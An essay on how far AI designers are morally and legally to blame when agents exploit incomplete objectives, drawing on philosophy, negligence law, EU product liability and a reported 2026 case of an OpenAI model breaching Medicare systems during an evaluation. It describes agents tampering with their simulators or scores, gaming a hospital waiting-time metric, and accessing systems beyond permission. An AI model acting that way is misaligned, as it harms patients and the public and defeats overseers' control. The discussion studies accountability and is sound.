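### Foreseeing the kind of failure

A designer might reply that she took reasonable care but never imagined the agent would touch the thresholds. Philosophers disagree about how much she had to imagine to be blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed she might break it. Others think it is enough that he believed someone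 might get hurt.

The stricter view, which blames designers only if they foresaw the particular loophole, would excuse them almost every time, since the loopholes that get through testing are usually ones nobody pictured. It also seems wrong in ordinary cases, since someone who throws bricks off a roof can be blamed without knowing whom they will hit. But if believing that "something might go wrong" is enough for blame, everyone who builds anything meets that standard, so it can't separate careful designers from careless ones.

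A sensible middle position is that the designer should foresee the failure in enough detail to know what precaution to take. The warning that agents sometimes tamper with whatever scores them isn't specific to electricity or simulators, but it still gives the designer a reason to stop the agent from editing the simulator. After years of published examples, she can hardly say she wasn't warned. An assistant that gradually changes what its users will consent to is a harder case, because a designer who vaguely expects this may not know what to do about it.

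### When ignorance is no excuse

Suppose instead that John thinks the button is a light switch. His mistake would normally excuse him, but not if it was his own fault, for example because he threw away the booklet that the fitness centre gave him when he started work, or ignored a sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission a "benighting act" if it leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they later commit. A designer commits one if she turns off the logs to save money, or reports an agent's score without ever watching the agent.

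How carefully someone should check before acting depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Guerrero, in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), compares two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, put his head round the door and shout. Jill is going to demolish the house, so she should check every room, perhaps twice. They start with the same evidence, but a mistake by Jill could kill someone. By the same reasoning, an engineer should examine the reward for an AI that controls an insulin pump much more closely than the reward for one that steers a boat in a video game.

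Now suppose Jill can't get into the cellar. It would be absurd for her to argue that she may go ahead because nobody could have searched it. She should find another way to check, or leave the house standing. She has a greater duty to be careful because she can't search the cellar.

Guerrero distinguishes people who have never thought about a question from people who know that they don't know the answer, and who are therefore taking a chance when they act. A designer who says that no objective could have been complete is admitting that she knew there might be loopholes she hadn't found. She may be blameless for not knowing about a particular loophole, but she may still be to blame for giving the system control of something dangerous when she knew she might have missed one.

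### Does this make designers to blame for everything?

A serious objection to this line of thought is that every designer in an open-ended domain knows some loophole remains and could always run one more test. If that knowledge is enough for blame, every failure is somebody's fault. Careful designers are then no better off than reckless ones, so blame gives nobody a reason to be careful.

If designers' duty is to take care in proportion to the danger, they can fulfil it and still have an agent fail. The objection would succeed if they instead had a duty to prevent every failure. Suppose two teams build similar agents to schedule hospital operations. One tests for six weeks, fixes nine loopholes, starts with a single ward, and stops the agent within an hour of finding a tenth loophole. The other releases its agent untested. Only the second team deserves blame, although both knew their objectives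 were incomplete.

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that blame for ignorance is almost never justified. If John is to blame for his mistake because he threw away the booklet, he must have been to blame for throwing it away. On their view, he was to blame for that only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't know, we have to look for an earlier act that left him ignorant of that, and so on until we find something he did knowing it was wrong. Often there is no such act. A new engineer whose employer never taught her to check which files an agent can edit might escape blame in this way.

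Many people find it too lenient to blame only those who knowingly do wrong. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds him the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never crossed her mind. But even if only knowing wrongdoing counts, experienced designers can be blamed in many cases. One example is a manager who is told that the tests are inadequate, believes that releasing the system would be wrong, and releases it anyway to meet a deadline.

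### The responsibility gap

So far, we have assumed that designers control a system enough to be blamed for what it does. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this assumption stops being true when machines learn.

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users learn how a product will behave from its instructions, whether written or implied, and so take over control from the maker.

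A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends on what happens to it after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody could remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. In another example, which is close to specification gaming, a robot dog learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, and it runs into a child. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Society must either give up these machines, which he thinks few people would accept, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

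This is a good argument that nobody is to blame for the particular half-hour wait, but a weaker one that nobody is to blame for installing the lift. Matthias says that a statistic such as "97 percent of lifts operate within 1 percent of their optimal performance" doesn't settle who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't fail. But people routinely use such figures to make decisions about risk. A hospital that knows how often the lifts go wrong can decide whether to use them for emergency patients, and we can blame it if it decides badly. Matthias allows something like this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

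Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this reply more fully. A commander who deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. So can the head of a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They also argue that the gap predates learning machines. Large organisations have long caused harm for which no single member was clearly to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

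Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still think the gap is real. They criticise Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if the risk were as low as technology allows and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions for AI are, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors decide by themselves what counts as good medical practice.

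The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues instead that today's self-driving cars and military robots don't act independently, because people set their goals, supervise them and can update or stop them. He compares them to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child may carry the gun and do most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult planned and supervised the robbery. To find the responsible people in other cases, he suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works.

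Some critics doubt that a car can collaborate with anyone and prefer to say that people use it as an instrument. Either description works only while people are actually supervising the car. Nyholm accepts that there could be a real gap in responsibility if people lost control of a machine altogether. But if they lost control because they stopped watching, we would have to ask why they stopped.

### Dividing the blame

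Nyholm's questions often have several answers, because one company may train a system, another may test it and a third may use it. For this reason Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI gives us an abundance of responsibility and not a gap. In the case of the electricity grid, we could divide it roughly like this:

| Who | What they usually control | Possible grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|
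| Engineer at the developer | The reward and what the agent can edit | Skipping a routine check, or hiding a known flaw |
| The developer's managers | The schedule, the budget and the decision to release | Cutting tests after a warning |
| Outside evaluator | The choice of tests and the wording of the report | Claiming more than the tests covered |
| Electricity company | Access to the live grid, monitoring and the off switch | Giving the agent access that nobody was watching |

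Blame on one of these grounds doesn't reduce blame on another. If the managers ignored a warning and the electricity company failed to monitor the agent, both can be fully to blame for the blackout, just as two people who push a car over a cliff together are each fully to blame for destroying it.

Engineers often have the least power over whether a system is released. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to blame technology developers for a risky release than to blame managers, because developers have less power over the decision. A 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog places most of the responsibility on the companies that use AI. It argues that they typically control the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, and that they can no longer deflect blame by saying they didn't know what the model was doing. That seems right for a bank that builds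 its own approval process around a model, but too harsh on a small firm that buys an agent, follows the instructions and has no way to discover that training rewarded the agent for cheating.

A company can be to blame even when no individual in it did anything very wrong. Suppose four teams each reasonably believe that another team has checked whether the agent can edit the simulator. The company should have made someone responsible for checking.

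### How much care the law requires

Courts were deciding how much care is enough long before AI. In a negligence case, the person harmed must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm.

Reasonable care is an objective standard. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that an unpaid hobbyist who builds an AI model would have to meet the same standard as a paid expert. Neither could plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. The standard is also based on how people should behave, not how they usually do. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tugboats had radios then, but the court still held the owners liable. So in a case about real harm, it might not be enough for OpenAI to argue that its choice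 of score for the boat was conventional.

The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed a rough test of how much care is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the man who should have been on board was away, and it sank with its cargo. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the amount by which it does so.

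Suppose $200,000 of extra testing would avert a 1 percent chance of a $50 million loss. The expected saving is 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000, which is more than the testing costs, so a developer who skips the testing is negligent. Now suppose a further $2 million of testing would avert another 0.2 percent chance of the same loss. The expected saving is only $100,000, so the developer doesn't have to pay for it. The duty of care therefore has a limit, even though the objective is still incomplete and some risk remains.

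The limit changes if the developer sells the system widely. If thirty customers each face the same 0.2 percent risk, the $2 million of testing saves an expected $3 million, so the developer should pay for it after all.

Designers rarely know the probabilities this precisely, and judges and juries seldom do the calculation. A developer who has never looked for loopholes might also claim in good faith that the risk seemed tiny, so looking for them has to count as one of the precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to simple cost-benefit analysis because it can obscure individual rights. If someone dies because a test was slightly too expensive, the harm is more than a financial loss to the developer.

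Courts also have to decide how precisely the defendant should have foreseen the harm. In common-law countries, they have usually required only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The court held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. Some lawyers fear that AI will behave so unexpectedly that even this test will leave victims without a remedy. But a developer who knows that agents tamper with tests would struggle to argue that a new way of tampering was a different kind of harm.

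### Defective products

A person injured by a product can sometimes get compensation without showing that anyone was careless. In much of the United States, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A victim of the blackout could suggest an alternative design in which the agent had no permission to edit its simulator.

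The developer has a weak defense here in arguing that no objective is complete, because the victim has to propose only one better design. The developer could still reply that the agent would have caused the blackout through another loophole, but would need evidence.

American courts haven't agreed whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims go ahead against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

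The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how the product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. The injured person doesn't have to prove fault. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one if that seems likely.

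Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find it while the product was on the market under the manufacturer's control. Member states can withhold this defence for some types of product.

This defence is much narrower than the excuse from impossibility. It concerns the specific defect that caused the harm, so a manufacturer can't argue only that some loophole always remains. It also depends on what existing knowledge made it possible to discover, regardless of what the company knew or could afford to find out. If an outside researcher could have found the loophole with known methods, the defence fails. It is most likely to help when a system does harm in a way that no existing test could have revealed.

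The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury and damage to private property or data, so a company that lost business in the blackout would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

### Unclear promises

Contract law can also hold whoever wrote an incomplete text responsible for its gaps. If a term has two reasonable meanings, courts may choose the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. EU law requires this when a business uses unclear terms with a consumer. Courts usually treat it as a last resort when companies negotiated the contract with the help of lawyers.

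Suppose a software company promises a hospital that its agent will "reduce average waiting times", and the agent does so by cancelling the appointments of patients who have waited longest. The company says it has kept its promise, but the hospital says "waiting times" obviously meant the time until patients saw a doctor. If a court found both readings reasonable, it could side with the hospital because the company chose the words.

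The court wouldn't have to find that the company had been careless. The rule assigns the loss to whoever was best placed to remove the ambiguity, which is also a fair way to treat a designer who left a gap on purpose to save time. However, it doesn't apply to a promise that is clear but unwise. If the contract had defined waiting time as the average over appointments still in the diary, the hospital would need another argument.

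### What designers do after a failure

The impossibility of completely specifying a reward excuses designers least for what they do after a failure. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. According to OpenAI, the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records.

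On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. "Our response here was not good enough," he said. He acknowledged that the hacks should not have happened, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

Of OpenAI's two admissions, the delay is easier to judge than the breach. To decide whether OpenAI was to blame for the breach, we would have to know what it could have foreseen in June, how it had isolated the model and how burdensome further precautions would have been. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". If he is right, the case for blame may be stronger, because simple attacks are easier to anticipate. We need to know much less to judge the delay, because gaps in the model's objective did not prevent anyone from sending an email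 in August.

Kwon's reason, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, was that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He said it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. Wanting to be accurate is reasonable, and a false alarm can do harm too, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning and followed it with details. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. A company that may be the only one to know about a breach has a particularly strong duty to tell the victim.

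OpenAI has since done some of what such a duty requires. It says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and is spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for others. This doesn't undo the delay, but it affects how much blame the company deserves now. After sending so many warnings, OpenAI could hardly describe another breach of the same kind as unforeseeable.

Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible because other people's agents may attack them deliberately, but it doesn't make the victims responsible for what OpenAI's model did. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

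When he apologized, the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law, and his apology did not establish legal liability. The government was also considering a requirement to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Under such a rule, a company that reported late could face a penalty even if nobody was to blame for the breach.
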